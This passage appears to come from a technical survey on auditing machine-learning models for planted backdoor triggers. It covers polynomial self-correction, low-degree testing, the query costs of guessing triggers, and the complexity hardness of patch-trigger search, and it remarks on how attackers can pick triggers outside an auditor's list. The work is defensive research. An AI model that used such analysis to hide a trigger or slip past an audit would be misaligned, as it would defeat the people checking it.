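Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Feldman to show why some assumption about the distribution of inputs is necessary. Removing a trigger is worthwhile only if it takes fewer resources than training a clean model from random labelled examples. Suppose a method could do this for every distribution. It would also have to work when the suspect model has no trigger and labels every query correctly. The method would then learn from queries more efficiently than from random examples, which Feldman's theorem rules out.

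Feldman's theorem rules this out, up to constant factors. Its proof shows that a learner can replace the queries with a stored sample of random labelled examples. The sample is large enough that any function in the class being learned has nearly the same error rate on it as on the full distribution. The learner runs the query-based method as if the sample were the entire distribution. It answers queries about inputs in the sample with their stored labels, and it can answer all other queries arbitrarily because those inputs have probability zero under the sample. The method has to work for every distribution, so it must find a function that is accurate on the sample and therefore also on the original distribution.

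The argument doesn't apply to a method that only needs to work for uniform inputs, because the stored sample is far from uniform over all possible inputs. Queries can help a lot when inputs are uniform. For example, cryptographers believe that no efficient method can learn the parity of an unknown set of features from noisy random examples, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm learns it efficiently from queries.

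For real-valued inputs distributed uniformly over a convex region, Goldwasser and colleagues correct the model's answers one at a time. To correct the answer at an input x*, they draw d + 1 points on a line through x*, fit a polynomial of degree d to the model's outputs there, and evaluate it at x*. They repeat this many times and take the median. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region, so corrupting every answer near x* does not help an attacker. The same attack defeats *randomized smoothing*, which takes its answers from inputs close to x*.

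In 100 dimensions, half of the sampled points lie in the last 0.7% of the segment from x* to the boundary, so a small error in an output can greatly change the fitted line's value at x*. The error grows by a factor of order n at degree 1 and up to about (nd²)^d at degree d.

### Testing for low degree under an unknown distribution

*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a function has degree at most d that assumes nothing about the input distribution. The tester can query the function at any real-valued input and draw samples from the unknown distribution. It always accepts a polynomial of degree at most d. If the function differs from every such polynomial on more than a fraction ε of the distribution, the tester rejects it with probability at least ⅔. It makes on the order of d⁵ + (d²/ε)·log(1/ε) queries, regardless of the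 number of features.

The tester uses the fact that the values of a polynomial at equally spaced points determine one another. For degree 1,

f(p) = 2f(p + q) − f(p + 2q).

The tester computes a corrected value of f at each point p near the origin by drawing many random steps q from a Gaussian distribution and taking the majority of the values they give for f(p). It extrapolates from these corrected values to points farther away. If further checks confirm that the corrected function is a polynomial, the tester compares it with the original on samples from the unknown distribution. It will usually miss a trigger that appears in much less than an ε fraction of these samples.

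In practice, outputs contain rounding errors, and the version of the theorem that allows for them guarantees acceptance only if the function is close to some polynomial of degree d at every input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this condition assumes there are no backdoored inputs, and that no efficient test can check it. Their own condition concerns average accuracy and takes only a few random samples to check. Feldman's argument does not apply to the theorem, because answering queries outside the sample arbitrarily would violate the requirement of closeness at every input. The permitted errors are also tiny, because Arora and colleagues allow them to grow by a factor exponential in a power of n, compared with a power of n in the method of Goldwasser and colleagues.

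The formula for f(p) doesn't work for binary features, since p + 2q is usually not a possible input. Amireddy and colleagues give a correction method that queries only 0/1 inputs. If a model exactly matches a degree-d polynomial except on slightly less than a 2^-(d+1) fraction of uniform inputs, their method computes the polynomial's value at any chosen input with probability at least ¾. For a fixed degree, the number of queries grows roughly as (log n)^d. At degree 2, the model can be wrong on almost one input in eight, so the method can recover the polynomial's value even at inputs that contain a 20-feature trigger.

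### What the auditor still has to supply

Choosing feature values helps only if the list of features includes everything the trigger depends on. An auditor who varies 1,000 words learns nothing about a trigger that depends on a different word, or on an unusual kind of space between words, because the tests hold those features fixed, just as stored data would.

The auditor also needs an input for every chosen combination of values. One-hot features can't vary freely, because exactly one is on at each position. Other combinations are contradictory, such as "contains no digits" and "contains a date in figures". The auditor can't control some features, such as whether a message comes from a real user, but can imitate the signs that a model might use to distinguish real messages from tests.

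Message length also limits these tests. If the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include each of 1,000 words, a message contains about 500 of them. If a message can hold only 50, a random selection includes a particular three-word trigger about once in 8,500 messages. Finding the trigger with 95% confidence then takes about 25,400 tests, compared with 24 when the auditor can use coin tosses.

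Even so, an auditor who chooses inputs needs far fewer of them than one who waits for a trigger to appear. Suppose a vocabulary has 65,536 tokens and a trigger consists of two particular tokens anywhere in a message. A message with 1,000 different tokens contains 499,500 pairs, so covering all 2.1 billion pairs takes at least 4,300 such messages. By the counting argument for covering arrays, about 92,000 random messages of this kind can cover every pair, and about 9 million can cover every set of three tokens. But these messages are gibberish, so the reference may not specify a correct response to them, and a trigger that also requires ordinary text won't fire.

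### Guessing the trigger

An auditor can avoid gibberish by inserting candidate triggers into ordinary inputs. Hwang and Seok (2026) analyse this approach for image classifiers in *What Response Marginals Miss*. The auditor draws candidates from a distribution they choose, applies each to several ordinary inputs, and measures how often the classifier returns the attacker's target class. Any candidate with a high enough success rate counts as a trigger, even if the attacker planted a different one.

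Let ρ be the probability that a candidate from the auditor's distribution works. To succeed with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

ln(2/δ) / ρ

candidates. If every candidate's success rate is at least η above or below the required rate, each of L candidates needs ln(4L/δ)/(2η²) ordinary inputs. For ρ = 0.001, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2, this comes to 3,689 candidates with 158 inputs each, or about 583,000 queries.

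The number of draws needed depends heavily on the auditor's guess about the attacker, but not on how often the trigger appears in deployment. If only one three-token phrase works and the auditor draws such phrases uniformly from a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, the formula gives about 10¹⁵ draws. If the auditor correctly narrows the choice to 10,000 phrases, about 37,000 draws are enough. An attacker who knows the list can pick a phrase outside it. Within a list of M candidates, no distribution can give every candidate a probability above 1/M.

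An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers can sometimes do much better. Hwang and Seok construct two collections of possible models, in which every model has the same success rate and every query returns each label equally often on average. In the first collection, wrong labels reveal separate pieces of information about which model the auditor has. In the second, a query may eliminate only one model. With 48 possible models, the best strategy takes 5 queries in the worst case for the first collection and 15 for the second. Trained image classifiers reproduced both numbers. If the auditor sees only whether the output is the target class, both collections take 47 queries. An attacker has an incentive to avoid leaking information through the other labels, so it is risky for an auditor to rely on the faster search.

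### Searching without any distribution

An auditor who samples ordinary inputs can only estimate how often a candidate trigger works. The patch-trigger problem is stricter because one patch setting must force the target class on every allowed input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that this problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete even if the auditor knows the network's weights, the position of the patch, the finite set of pixel values it can contain and the target class.

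The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of m conditions on yes-or-no variables. The patch sets some of the variables, and the rest of the input sets the others. The network counts how many conditions hold and returns the target class if the count is below m − ½. A patch therefore works on every input exactly when no choice of the remaining variables satisfies all m conditions. Deciding whether such a patch exists is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ.

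The theorem also applies to audits that use robustness verifiers, which decide whether a network's answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs. An auditor who ran a verifier on every possible black-and-white patch of 100 pixels would need about 10³⁰ calls. The theorem implies that no general method can work with a number of calls that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

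Searching over continuous pixel values is a different problem from searching over black-and-white patches. In the network from the proof, a patch value of ½ makes a variable count as neither true nor false, so even the condition "u or not u" fails. The search can therefore return a trigger in a clean network, although no black-and-white patch has the same effect. It is an open question whether the continuous problem is equally hard.

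The theorem describes the worst case, and many networks may be much easier to check. If a two-valued model's design limits it to degree 3, the halving search's 5,300 queries are enough to check it, provided the auditor can set all its features freely.
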